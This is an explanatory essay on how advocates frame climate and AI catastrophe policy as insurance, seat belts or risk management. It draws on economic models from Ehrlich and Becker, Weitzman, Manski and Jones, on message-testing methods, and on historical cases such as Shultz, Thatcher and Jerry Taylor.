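# Insurance and seat belt comparisons in communicating catastrophic risk from climate change and AI

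## What does it mean to present catastrophe policy as insurance?

People who want governments to act against climate change or dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) often compare the policies they favour to insuring a house or wearing a seat belt. People take these precautions without expecting a fire or a crash, and advocates argue that a society should likewise pay something now to guard against a disaster that may never come. They also hope the comparison lets them raise the possibility of catastrophe and still sound sensible.

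George Shultz and James Baker, both former Republican secretaries of state, used the insurance argument when they proposed a US carbon tax in the *Wall Street Journal* in February 2017. In a passage quoted in the Miller Center's *Coming around to a carbon tax*, they granted that people could question how far humans cause climate change. But they thought the risks of future warming were severe enough to hedge, and wrote that "the responsible and conservative response should be to take out an insurance policy". In Scientific American's interview *A Republican Secretary of State Urges Action on Climate Change*, Shultz recalled that the Reagan administration only needed people who doubted the damage to the ozone layer to admit to "at least a little doubt" about their own view. The argument can therefore work on listeners whom climate scientists haven't convinced, provided they accept that the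 harm would be severe if it came and that the tax costs little by comparison.

The AI message closest to this one comes from economics. In *Preventing the terminator scenario*, an issue of an investment newsletter, Klement asked whether "even a tiny chance" of AI destroying humanity should make us invest in prevention, then summarised a model by Charles Jones of Stanford University. Jones starts from an analogy with insurance. If a statistical life in the United States is worth $10 million, a government or an insurer should be willing to pay $100,000 to cut one person's risk of death by one percentage point. A listener who accepts this argument assumes that there is a small chance of disaster, as with climate, that a price for one death at a time still makes sense when everybody might die together, and, less obviously, that the money would lower the risk. An insurer promises a payout in writing,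 but nobody can promise that a given sum spent on AI safety will lower the risk by one percentage point.

### Facts and borrowed judgements

Framing means presenting an issue so that one aspect stands out. A speaker can describe the same carbon tax as a burden on drivers or as an insurance premium against floods, and both descriptions can be accurate.

The insurance comparison borrows a judgement from a familiar case, whereas some other framing works by stating selected facts. A short text can do both. In a September 2026 post, Khanna (2026), a member of the US Congress, passed on an estimate by a researcher who had just left the AI company Anthropic that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction. Readers who doubt the figure can ask where it came from. Khanna then called for a federal agency "like we have for nuclear power and airplanes". This comparison gives no information about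 AI, and Khanna is counting on readers who already approve of aviation regulators to approve of an AI agency too.

Researchers who study metaphor call the familiar case the source domain and the new one the target domain. *The climate battle in America* (Gaele, Okonski and Martinez-Cruz, 2025) lists several metaphors that are common in American talk about the climate, and each source domain brings its own judgement. Someone who thinks of the planet as a mother may feel guilty about neglecting her. The "disaster preparedness" frame, also on the list, urges action as insurance against devastating consequences and so presents it as prudent. That judgement can fail to transfer to the target domain. Some listeners may not think well of insurance to begin with. Others will approve of insuring a house but deny the likeness, arguing that house fires have a long statistical record and extinction by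 AI has none.

Advocates use three main framings. In an insurance framing, the speaker presents a policy as a modest cost now against an unlikely but severe loss, as Shultz and Baker did. In a seat belt framing, the speaker compares a policy to a routine safety device that makes an accident less harmful. In a risk-management framing, which is broader, the speaker treats a threat as one of the risks that firms, armies and households plan for, without claiming that it will happen. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) is a recent example. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, which they can do without predicting one, and Carpenter wants it to run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

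Presenting catastrophe policy as insurance rests on the principle that the bigger the potential damage, the lower the bar for taking a risk seriously. *Big bang, low bar* (2023) tries to turn this principle into a slogan, and complains that educated people have no stock phrase for it comparable to "correlation is not causation". Insurance and seat belts are obvious candidates for such a phrase, since most adults already follow the principle when they buy a policy or get into a car.

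Advocates can present a catastrophic risk as ordinary without comparing it to insurance or seat belts. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends worry about AI against the charge that it resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that a large enough prize justifies a bet at any odds. The post replies that 10% is "a normal probability" and gives the example of a library that hands out free ice cream one day a week. This reply only helps with listeners who accept a probability near 10%. An insurance framing should also work on people who would say 1%, which is a large part of why advocates like it.

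### Insurance, self-insurance and self-protection

Almost none of these policies is insurance in the strict sense. Economists take their vocabulary from *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972), and *Prevention and precaution* (Courbage, Rey and Treich) surveys the work that followed. Market insurance transfers a risk to someone else. Insuring a house doesn't make a fire less likely or less damaging, but the insurer pays the owner afterwards. Self-insurance, a confusing name because no insurer is involved, is spending that reduces the loss if it occurs. Self-protection is spending that makes the loss less likely.

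| Measure | Compensates after the loss | Shrinks the loss | Makes the loss less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire insurance | Yes | No | No |
| Seat belt | No | Yes | No |
| Smoke alarm | No | Yes | No |
| Good brakes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Emission cuts | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI safety testing | No | Sometimes | Yes |

Courbage and colleagues class seat belts as reducing the damage from an accident, and good brakes as reducing both its likelihood and its damage. A smoke alarm belongs with the seat belt, because it doesn't prevent a fire but gives people time to limit the damage. The Environmental Law Institute classes mitigation (cutting emissions) as lowering the likelihood of climate impacts, and adaptation (such as building sea walls) as lowering the damage from them. Emission cuts also limit warming, which should make the floods that do come milder, so they belong with good brakes. AI safety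 testing is mainly self-protection, meaning that it lowers the likelihood of harm, because a developer who finds dangerous behaviour before release can fix the model or withhold it. Operators may also learn from the tests how to contain a failure, which would reduce the damage.

Whether a measure reduces the size of a loss or its probability depends on what one counts as the loss. A seat belt makes injuries in a crash less severe, but it also makes death on the road less likely. Human extinction does not vary in severity, so a measure can only help by making it less likely. Any such measure has to count as self-protection, even if its supporters call it a seat belt.

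Ehrlich and Becker had in mind fires and burglaries, which strike one household at a time, whereas climate change is a systematic risk, as Brookings' *Enhancing climate change resilience through self-protection, public investment, and market insurance* points out. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes the central role of insurance as spreading risk. That is hard to do when everyone may suffer the loss together, so policy presented as insurance has to make the loss smaller or less likely instead. Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, accordingly apply self-insurance and self-protection to whole countries, and Kane and Shogren (2000), in *Linking Adaptation and Mitigation in Climate Change Policy*, treat climate policy as a search for the best mix of mitigation and adaptation. Insurance as a message is a separate subject from the actual insurance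 that companies sell for AI accidents, a market from which insurers are retreating, according to Allen (2026) in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*.

Suppose a household has a $300,000 house and $100,000 in savings, and the chance of losing the house to fire this year is 1 in 500. The expected loss is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, or $600. Insurers also have to pay staff and shareholders, so suppose the premium, the price of protection, is $800. People who buy at that price are risk averse, which means that they will pay more than the expected loss to be rid of a risk. If this household buys the insurance, it ends the year with $399,200 whether or not the house burns down.

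Some arguments about AI also multiply probability by loss, but without the comparison to insurance. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) estimates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation, roughly a thousandth of the world's population. A risk-averse person would want to pay more for that reduction than the expected lives saved would justify on their own.

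Now suppose the household skips the insurance and spends $300 on new wiring that halves the chance of a fire. If no fire comes, it ends the year with $399,700. If one does come, it is left with $99,700, which is $300 worse than if it had never called the electrician. Self-protection improves the odds and makes every single outcome slightly worse. In the notation that Courbage and colleagues use, lightly simplified, a person who spends on self-insurance tries to make this as large as possible:

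p · u(w − L(y) − c(y)) + (1 − p) · u(w − c(y))

and a person who spends on self-protection tries to maximise this:

p(x) · u(w − L − c(x)) + (1 − p(x)) · u(w − c(x))

Here w is wealth, L the loss, p its probability, c the cost of the precaution, and u the satisfaction a person gets from a given amount of wealth. The letters y and x stand for the amount of each precaution. The precaution changes L in the first line and p in the second.

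Dionne and Eeckhoudt proved in 1985, as Courbage and colleagues recount, that more risk-averse people always choose more self-insurance, which reduces the size of a loss, but do not always choose more self-protection, or prevention, which reduces its probability. In the simplest version of the model, greater risk aversion leads to more prevention when the probability of loss is below one half and to less when it is above. Later researchers found that this threshold varies with a person's preferences, though risk aversion still tends to favour prevention when the probability is near zero. On this point, the insurance comparison therefore holds for a small chance of catastrophe, even though "insurance" is the wrong word for prevention. It fits someone who puts the chance of an AI disaster at 1% better than someone who puts it at 60%.

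If a precaution may fail, even the link between risk aversion and self-insurance no longer holds, because the buyer might pay for the precaution and still suffer the full loss. Engineers have learned how well seat belts work through many crash tests, but nobody can test AI safeguards in a real catastrophe.

### How to test whether a message sounds ordinary

A message test measures how people respond to different wordings of an appeal. Researchers recruit participants, usually online, and decide at random who reads which text. If participants chose for themselves, those who picked the insurance text might already differ from the others. With enough participants, random assignment spreads Republicans, worriers and homeowners fairly evenly across the groups, so a later difference larger than chance would produce comes from the texts. A control group gets a neutral message or none.

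What a study can show depends on its control group. If the control group reads nothing, an insurance text might do better only because it reminded people that climate change exists. Gaele and colleagues, who studied a war metaphor, gave their control group a neutral article on the same subject. They cut the figurative language, replaced exclamation marks with full stops, and removed the number of years in the experts' warnings so that readers would not fix on the deadline. A study of insurance framing needs even more care, because the framing contains a claim about price as well as a comparison. If only the insurance text describes the policy as cheap, a difference in support may be due entirely to the price claim.

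Researchers often report the result as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary). If people rate a policy from 1 to 7 with a standard deviation of 1.5, a message that moves the average by 0.3 points has a d of 0.2, which researchers usually call small. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. For 80% power under the usual statistical threshold, a study needs roughly 400 people in each group to detect a d of 0.2 and about 64 to detect a d of 0.5.

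Gaele and colleagues calculated that 119 participants would give them a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They recruited 145 and kept 126 after exclusions, which is enough for the sample as a whole. Only 63 of those people were Republicans, so a finding about Republicans alone is less certain. A study of this size could also miss a small effect.

"Ordinary, not alarmist" is too vague to put on a questionnaire, so researchers have to ask more specific questions. They can ask how likely readers think the disaster is, for example on a scale from 0 to 100. If an insurance text raises that number, it may be increasing support in the usual way, by persuading people that the danger is greater, with little contribution from the comparison itself. Researchers can also ask how afraid readers feel, because a person can think a disaster improbable and still dread it.

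Researchers can also ask readers whether the speaker seems to exaggerate. Lind (2026) makes this charge in the title of *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, and it concerns the messenger as much as the threat. Gaele and colleagues describe an earlier climate study in which researchers asked readers whether an article was biased. That question is similar, but readers can find a text biased without finding it exaggerated. A fair test also needs an extra group that reads an openly alarming text, because advocates claim that insurance language sounds calmer than warnings of doom, and a comparison with a bland control article cannot test that claim.

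Support for the policy matters most to advocates, but on its own it is weak evidence about tone, because frightened people may support a policy too. If the comparison works as advocates hope, readers of an insurance text will rate the disaster about as likely as the control group does, feel little extra fear, suspect less exaggeration than readers of the alarming text, and support the policy more. Readers of a seat belt text might also decide that a danger requiring only a seat belt must be minor, and only the first question would reveal this.

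## Who made the insurance case for climate policy, and why?

The politicians and scientists who brought insurance into the climate debate had no message tests to guide them. Margaret Thatcher (1990), then the British prime minister, made an early version of the case in a speech to the Second World Climate Conference in Geneva. She granted that nobody could yet say with certainty that people had caused the apparent rise in temperature, or how far it would go. But she warned that the models could also be underestimating the warming, in which case countries that had waited would be in deep trouble. She therefore saw measures such as energy efficiency and replanting forests as "a sort of premium on insurance against fire, flood or other disaster". She added that these measures would bring benefits such as cleaner air and lower energy costs even if the gloomier predictions proved wrong. Fire insurance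 has no such side benefits, so Thatcher was offering something better than insurance, and listeners who accepted it may have done so for the cleaner air.

*Climate Change in the Media* (Painter, 2013) recounts how Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, regularly used the comparison in lectures. He asked who in the audience owned a home, who had ever had a house fire, and who had fire insurance. Many owned homes, very few had had a fire, and most had insurance. He then pointed out that they were paying to guard against something with less than a 1% chance of happening, whereas the risk to the climate was much higher. His argument differs slightly from the one Shultz and Baker made in 2017 for paying a premium against a disaster that might never come. Schneider thought climate damage was much more likely than a house fire, and he used insurance to make the demand for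 certainty look odd.

Other advocates used insurance to defend the cost of climate policy. In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern estimated that moving to a low-carbon economy would cost about 1% of world GDP a year. Painter quotes an Australian commentator, Hartcher, who answered objections to the cost by saying that the world already spent 3.5% of GDP on insurance, not counting life insurance. Stern later raised his estimate to 2 or 3%, which is much closer to that figure.

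### Shultz and the ozone layer

Shultz had been telling the story of Reagan and the ozone layer for several years before he proposed a carbon tax with Baker. In the interview with Scientific American, Shultz, then 92, said that he and Reagan had discussed the matter privately and settled on an insurance policy. The result was the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. MIT News reported much the same account from a 2014 talk. Physics Today's *Climate warriors skirmish in the media over ozone memories* quotes a March 2015 *Washington Post* article in which Shultz asked why the country didn't follow Reagan's example on climate change.

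Government papers from 1987, described in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), also show that Reagan's cabinet was split over the decision. A group around the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, questioned both the science and the cost. In May the president's Council of Economic Advisers, which had started out sceptical, calculated that freezing production of the chemicals and then cutting it by 20% would avoid about 992,900 deaths in the United States and bring benefits worth about 100 times the cost. On 18 June Reagan wrote in his diary that he didn't have the answers, but by 24 June he had approved every option that Shultz's State Department supported. The chief US negotiator credited Shultz's work behind the scenes, and the archive's researchers think the economists' analysis must have mattered a great deal too.

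Shultz and Reagan may well have talked about insurance in private, but the economists made their case by comparing costs with benefits. With benefits at 100 times the costs, nobody had to be risk averse to accept it. If their figures assumed that the scientists were right about ozone, a doubter who gave the scientists only one chance in ten would still have expected ten dollars of benefit for each dollar spent. When insurance is that cheap, it is much easier to persuade people by asking them to admit a little doubt. It is harder to persuade them to accept a carbon tax. In Power Line's *Taking the Wrong Lessons from the Gipper on Climate*, a conservative who greatly admired Shultz nevertheless rejected the argument that Reagan would have embraced a carbon tax as insurance.

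### Risk management for a business audience

Some advocates preferred to talk about risk management. Paulson (2014), who was Treasury secretary during the 2008 financial crisis, told fellow Republicans in the *New York Times* article *The Coming Climate Crash* that "risk management is a conservative principle". He argued that waiting for more information looks cautious but isn't, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries and some changes can't be reversed. He worried most about "small but deep holes", which people are unlikely to fall into but could hardly climb out of. He never used the word insurance. The article wasn't especially calm either, as it begins with a crisis and describes the reader flying in slow motion towards a mountain. Readers who were persuaded may have been frightened as well as impressed by the prudence.

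Paulson was also promoting a research project that he chaired with Michael Bloomberg and the investor Tom Steyer, and Shultz sat on its risk committee. The project's report, *Risky Business* (Gordon, 2014), treated the American climate as a company treats its exposures, looking at unlikely, costly outcomes as well as the most likely ones. It found a 1-in-20 chance that more than $701 billion of existing coastal property would lie below sea level by 2100. Gordon pointed out that an American has about the same chance of developing colon cancer. The report recommended no particular policy, so it gave no figure for the premium, and readers could accept its findings without agreeing to pay for anything.

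In May 2014, before the report came out, the project surveyed about 400 finance professionals. According to slides by Gordon, most of them thought that climate change was happening and would probably affect the economy, but on average they ranked it 12th out of 15 risks. The economist Gernot Wagner wrote in *“Risky Business” stands out in growing sea of climate reports* that the project had got the framing exactly right. He later published the book *Climate Shock* (2015) with Martin Weitzman, an economist known for work on extreme climate outcomes. The insurance comparison is still in use, and the economist Charles Manski recommended it again in Northwestern University's *US climate policy should be thought of more like insurance* (2026).

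### How Jerry Taylor changed sides

Jerry Taylor is a good example for advocates who think the insurance argument can convert opponents. He worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, from 1991 to 2014, and argued against climate policy for most of that time. He was already thinking in terms of insurance, which shows that people can accept the comparison and still oppose climate policy. He told Roberts (2015), in *The arguments that convinced a libertarian to support aggressive action on climate*, that while at Cato he had thought climate change would probably turn out to be a minor problem and that the "premiums" for dealing with it were too high.

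Taylor's doubts began with a television debate in the early 2000s, according to *How A Professional Climate Change Denier Discovered The Lies* (Lerner, 2017). He had said on air that the climate scientist James Hansen greatly overestimated future warming in his 1988 Senate testimony. His opponent, the climate advocate Joe Romm, dared him to reread the testimony. Taylor did, and described the result in On the Media's *How to Turn Climate Change Skeptics Into Advocates*. Hansen had given several scenarios, and the one Taylor was quoting was wrong about how much greenhouse gas people would emit. For the scenario closest to actual emissions, the temperature forecast was about right. Taylor went back to the sceptical scientists who had supplied the claim and concluded that they had known this all along. He stopped arguing about the science and argued about the cost of climate policy instead.

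Jonathan Adler, a libertarian law professor, then weakened the economic argument. He pointed out that people who believe in property rights can't excuse harm to one person by citing a larger gain for someone else.

The last was Bob Litterman, a former head of risk management at Goldman Sachs who also sat on the board of the World Wildlife Fund. He visited Taylor's office and told him he was having the wrong argument. Taylor and the environmentalists were disputing the most likely amount of warming, but investors don't plan only for the most likely outcome. If they did, they would put everything into shares, which usually earn more than bonds. They also hold bonds because shares sometimes crash. Investors pay a lot to avoid a risk they can't spread, such as a crash in the whole market. Climate change is a risk of this kind, since no investment could compensate the whole world for the damage.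 So it makes sense to pay for emission cuts even if the sceptics are right that mild warming is the most likely outcome. Taylor told Lerner that his thought after Litterman left was "there's nothing but rubble here".

In *What Changed My Mind About Climate Change?*, Taylor (2019) made his own version of the insurance case by comparing cutting emissions to buying bonds, which means giving up some return in exchange for stability. Scientists then expected a doubling of greenhouse gases to warm the planet by anything from 1.5°C to 4.5°C. He admitted that the comparison is imperfect, because investors have long records of past returns and nobody has run this experiment with the atmosphere before. He counted this ambiguity, or uncertainty about the probabilities, as one more reason to cut emissions.

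Taylor's case shows that a well-informed opponent can find the hedging argument convincing, but it is much weaker evidence that the argument changed his mind. By the time Litterman called, Taylor had stopped trusting the sceptics' science and had heard Adler's argument about property. He also told Roberts that the evidence for climate change had kept getting stronger, and that federal regulation was coming anyway, which made a carbon tax look attractive by comparison. It is therefore unclear whether he would have changed his mind without Litterman. Other libertarians changed their minds too, including a writer at the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, who emphasised the accumulating scientific evidence.

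Even the date of Taylor's conversion is uncertain. In 2015 he said it happened "five or six years ago", while MasterResource, a free-market energy blog hostile to him, traces it to a 2012 meeting with Litterman. The blog alleges that he hoped for money from the left, and notes that Litterman later chaired the board of the Niskanen Center, the think tank Taylor founded. Taylor's explanation, in E&E News' *Ex-skeptic on the libertarian case for climate action*, is that Cato had no room for anyone arguing for a carbon tax.

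Taylor's later experience as a lobbyist is probably more useful to communicators than the story of his conversion. The Niskanen Center at first avoided the science when it lobbied Republicans in Congress, telling them instead that climate regulation was coming whether they liked it or not and that a carbon tax was the better option. Taylor told On the Media that this didn't work because Republicans who saw no significant risk had no reason to act. He found that they did respond to talk of climate change as "a risk just like any other". That is a lobbyist's impression of private meetings, but it fits his own history, since he had lost confidence in the sceptics' science before he met Litterman.

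### Why communicators recommended it

Advisers on climate communication wanted an answer to people who used uncertainty as a reason to wait. *The Uncertainty Handbook* (2015), by Adam Corner, Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues, sets out 12 principles for scientists, policymakers and campaigners. The fourth, as summarised in Corner's *How to communicate effectively about climate change uncertainty* (2015), is to shift from talking about uncertainty to talking about risk. Politicians, business leaders and soldiers routinely make decisions about risks without waiting for proof. The public often takes "uncertainty" to mean that scientists don't know anything, as Painter points out, but most people have some practice with risk from house insurance, medical treatment or pensions.

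The handbook also drew on research concluding that greater uncertainty about the climate is a reason to cut emissions more. This follows if each extra degree of warming does more damage than the last. If damage grew with the square of warming, for example, a certain 3°C would do 9 units of damage. An even chance of 1.5°C or 4.5°C has the same average warming, but the average damage would be (2.25 + 20.25) / 2, or 11.25 units. The expected loss is a quarter higher, even without risk aversion. If damage rose in a straight line with temperature, it would be the same in both cases.

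Corner still wanted communicators to begin with what scientists know and to be clear about their consensus, but Jeff Spross wanted progressives to talk less about science. In The Week's *Do climate skeptics believe in insurance?*, Spross argued that asking people "Do you believe in science?" mostly amounts to asking which tribe they belong to, and suggested asking whether they believe in insurance instead. People can learn from science that they are running a risk, he wrote, but not what to do about it. He likened climate policy to a motorcyclist's helmet and leather jacket, so his version is closer to a seat belt framing.

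Spross's figures weaken the comparison. He put the cost of climate policy at around 4.8% of world GDP by 2100, and the loss from climate change at up to 5% if countries kept to their current efforts. Few households would pay a premium nearly as large as the loss it covers. He replied that other models predict far greater losses, and that a 5% fall in GDP from floods and famine is morally much worse than a 5% fall from taxes. Both replies are reasonable, but a policy this expensive doesn't look like a small, routine expense. Spross also thought the wealthy should pay for it, which is unlikely to appeal to the conservatives he hoped to reach.

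### What newspapers printed

Newspapers seldom used this language. Painter and his colleagues analysed about 350 articles published from 2007 to 2012 in three newspapers in each of six countries: Australia, France, India, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. The articles covered melting Arctic sea ice and three reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body. The researchers counted every frame in each article, so the percentages add up to more than 100%. According to the Reuters Institute's *Most news reports about climate change focused on disaster or uncertainty* (2013), 82% of the articles contained a disaster narrative, and a similar proportion dealt with uncertainty. Only 26% contained what Painter called explicit risk, and it was the dominant tone in just three articles.

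Painter counted an article as explicit risk if it gave numerical probabilities, used the word "risk", or drew on everyday ideas such as insurance and betting, so insurance comparisons must have been rarer than explicit risk as a whole. Scientists were partly responsible for the focus on disaster, since 70% of the articles on the panel's reports quoted scientists or their reports in terms of disaster. Half of the articles on the panel's 2012 report on extreme weather, which had "managing the risks" in its title, used explicit risk, but far fewer articles covered that report. In 2015 Painter was still asking why journalists hardly ever used the language of risk, according to the Reuters Institute's *Special edition of academic journal on climate change includes commentary* (2015). He had also called for research into which risk metaphors work on the public, and with which groups.

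The objections have since changed, at least in Britain, where *Climate Change in the UK media* (Painter, 2025) describes a shift in press coverage from questioning the science to questioning the solutions. Advocates adopted the insurance comparison mainly to answer doubts about the science, and it helps them less when the dispute is over which policies to adopt. Thatcher's proposed insurance was energy efficiency and forests, and Shultz's was a carbon tax and energy research. Supporters of research into solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, have also called that insurance, in case emission cuts come too late. In *The Conservative Case for a Carbon Tax* (2015), Taylor rejected the view that geoengineering is preferable to limiting emissions. Both sides can call their approach insurance, so they have to argue about costs, side effects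 and whether the technology would work.

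## Does the reasoning behind insurance apply to catastrophes?

In a 2014 article for the Institute for Energy Research, a free-market think tank, Robert Murphy, an economist who opposes carbon taxes, imagined a company trying to sell you climate insurance in 2050. The company's computer models show a 1 in 500 chance that you will lose 20% of your income in 2100, and it offers protection for 3.4% of your income that year, 2050. Murphy wrote that you would of course not want the deal.

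The premium comes from the United Nations climate panel, which estimated that aggressive climate policy would cost 3.4% of consumption by 2050. The 20% is a 2010 White House estimate of the damage from 9°C of warming. The probability of that much warming by 2100 is Murphy's own rough estimate, and he admitted that nobody could derive it precisely from the panel's charts.

### What the policy is worth

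The expected loss is 20% of income divided by 500, or 0.04%, so the company charges 85 times the expected loss. In Murphy's example of ordinary fire insurance, a household pays $600 to cover an expected loss of $500.

To work out how much more than the expected loss a risk-averse person would pay for insurance, economists often assume constant relative risk aversion, which means that a person's attitude to risking a given share of income doesn't depend on how rich they are. With a coefficient of 3, which is fairly cautious, the satisfaction from an income c is −1/(2c²), so someone whose income has halved values an extra dollar eight times as much as before.

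Set income at 1. Without insurance, the customer has 1 with probability 0.998 and 0.8 with probability 0.002. With insurance, the customer has 1 − π for certain, where π is the premium. The highest premium worth paying makes these equally good (the minus sign and the 2 cancel out):

1/(1 − π)² = 0.998 × 1/1² + 0.002 × 1/0.8² = 1.001125

π = 1 − 1/√1.001125 ≈ 0.0006, or about 0.06% of income

Murphy is therefore right about the deal he described. Even a cautious customer should refuse to pay more than 0.06%, and the company wants about 60 times that.

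Suppose the loss is 90% instead of 20%. Since 1/0.1² is 100, the right-hand side becomes 0.998 + 0.2 = 1.198, and π is about 8.6%. The customer should now accept, even though the disaster is no more likely.

| Loss, at a probability of 1 in 500 | Expected loss | Highest premium worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of income | 0.04% | 0.06% |
| 50% | 0.10% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 0.16% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 0.18% | 8.6% |
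| 99% | 0.20% | 78% |

The expected loss rises about fivefold from the top of the table to the bottom, while the premium rises more than a thousandfold. Murphy's 3.4% becomes a fair price at a loss of about 84%. The fair price depends mostly on how bad the worst outcomes could be, which economists know very little about.

The probability is also open to dispute. Murphy reads the panel's chart as showing a 17% chance of 9°C by about 2145 on the path with the highest emissions. At 17%, avoiding even a 20% loss would be worth about 4.5% of income, though the loss would come decades later and only if emissions followed that path. In the World Economic Forum's *Would we benefit from climate insurance?*, economist Noah Kaufman thought the closest thing to a consensus was a 1 to 5% chance of a climate event that threatens civilisation, if governments adopt no strong policy.

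Murphy also treats the whole cost of climate policy as the premium for insurance against catastrophe, but emission cuts would prevent some ordinary damage as well. He had argued in an earlier post that this damage was likely to be smaller than the cost of the policy, but he didn't claim it was zero. The premium should be only the part of the 3.4% that the ordinary benefits don't cover. If the catastrophic loss were only 20%, that part would still have to be below 0.06% for the policy to be worthwhile, so the ordinary benefits would have to cover nearly all of the cost.

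### Weitzman and fat tails

Murphy's 20% is close to a figure that Martin Weitzman had already criticized. In a well-known economic model of climate change, 10°C of warming reduces world output by 19%. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) calculated that if the economy grew by 2% a year, this loss would leave world output in two centuries at 44 times its present size instead of 55 times. The planet was last that warm more than 30 million years ago, and he wasn't convinced that such a change would do so little harm. He noted, however, that the model's damage formula was only meant for low temperatures.

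Weitzman's larger argument was about how quickly the probability of outcomes falls as they get more extreme. A distribution has a thin tail if the probability falls exponentially or faster, and a fat tail if it falls more slowly. He compared a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed curve for how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. He set both to give a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. For 10°C or more, the fat-tailed curve gives a 1.4% chance and the thin-tailed curve less than one in a million. It is hard to tell from evidence which curve is right, because nobody has observed warming on that scale.

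If the tail is fat, holding greenhouse gases at 500 parts per million instead of 700 cuts the chance of 10°C of warming from 3.2% to 0.83%. Weitzman took this large reduction as a sign that the main purpose of limiting greenhouse gases is "effectively to buy insurance against catastrophic global warming".

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) had earlier taken the argument to an extreme, in what became known as the dismal theorem. The premium formula roughly illustrates the theorem. Under that formula, each halving of what people have left makes the harm four times as large. If each further halving is more than a quarter as likely as the one before, it adds more to the expected harm than the last, and the total has no limit. Society should then pay almost anything to avoid the risk.

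Weitzman avoided this conclusion by capping the harm. He used a parameter that resembles the value of a statistical life but represents what people would give up to lower the chance that civilisation or the natural world is destroyed. The premium then depends heavily on this parameter, and he could say only that it is presumably very big. He put the chance of warming eventually exceeding 10°C at 5%, but called such figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

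The economist William Nordhaus, who built the model with the 19% figure, stressed in 2010 that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the structure of the uncertainty and on people's aversion to risk. If the harm has a ceiling, for example, the expected harm is finite however fat the tail. In 2016 Murphy and two co-authors complained that supporters of carbon taxes were abandoning cost-benefit analysis, partly because of fat tails. The complaint has some merit, because an unlimited expected loss gives a government no basis for deciding how much to spend. The same argument could also apply to asteroids or engineered viruses, and the government would then have to spend everything on each of them.

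The case for cutting emissions may not depend on a fat tail. At 700 parts per million, Weitzman's thin-tailed curve gives a 29% chance of at least 5°C of warming, slightly more than the 25% on the fat-tailed curve. Someone who thinks 5°C would be ruinous has a good reason to pay for emissions cuts on either curve. Weitzman also granted that a fat tail makes little practical difference unless damage at high temperatures is far worse than the usual formula implies.

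### Manski's rule for choosing without probabilities

Charles Manski doubts that anyone can supply trustworthy probabilities for the climate. In *Credible Climate Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026), he objects to the common practice of averaging the forecasts of many climate models, because there is no agreed basis for weighting them. He also complains that mainstream reports dwell on the damage from warming (the loss, in insurance terms) and neglect the cost of preventing it (the premium), while contrarian reports do the opposite.

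He recommends a decision rule called minimax regret. A policy's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best available policy would have in the same circumstances. A planner works out each policy's regret in every case that the evidence can't rule out, then chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. In this invented example, the losses combine the cost of the policy with the damage from climate change, as a percentage of world output.

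| Policy | Loss if the climate is mild | Loss if the climate is severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest cuts | 3 | 21 | 9 |
| Strong cuts | 5 | 12 | 2 |

If the climate turns out mild, strong cuts will leave the world 2 points worse off than modest cuts would have, but if it turns out severe, modest cuts will leave the world 9 points worse off than strong ones would have. The rule therefore favours strong cuts, and applying it doesn't require an estimate of how likely a severe climate is.

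Maximin, a more cautious rule, compares only the worst result of each policy. Suppose that strong cuts barely help in a severe climate, reducing the loss only to 20 instead of 12. Maximin still selects strong cuts, because 20 is less than 21. Minimax regret now selects modest cuts, whose largest regret is 1 point, compared with 2 for strong cuts. Manski rejects maximin as too conservative. His own rule, minimax regret, is closer to what a sensible buyer of insurance does, since it considers the price as well as the disaster.

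Manski and two colleagues have applied the rule to disagreements between climate models and to the dispute over how much to discount costs and benefits for later generations. Manski concedes that their model was simple. It left out uncertainty about future emissions and about the damage from warming, and it measured welfare by world output regardless of who receives it. The rule doesn't settle the argument about extremes either, because someone still has to decide which cases are possible. Adding one terrible case can change the answer, much as raising the loss from 20% to 90% did for Murphy's customer.

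### Jones and the price of a 1% risk from AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) values removing a 1% risk of death at $100,000, based on the $10 million that US agencies put on a statistical life when they write safety rules. He notes that this is more than annual US output per person, which is about $85,000. But the payment protects decades of remaining life, so if the danger might arrive at some point in the next 10 to 20 years, people could reasonably pay 5 to 10% of their income each year until then.

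This assumes that the money would remove the whole risk. Nobody has measured how well such spending works, so Jones picks values and varies them. In his central case the risk is 1% over ten years, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, a second year's worth would remove half of what was left, and so on:

risk remaining = 0.5% + 0.5% × (½)ⁿ

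where n is the total spent, measured in years of GDP. The best choice turns out to be 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or 1.58 years of GDP in all. That lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. In other words, the country would give up almost a sixth of its output for a decade to be rid of a third of a percentage point of risk.

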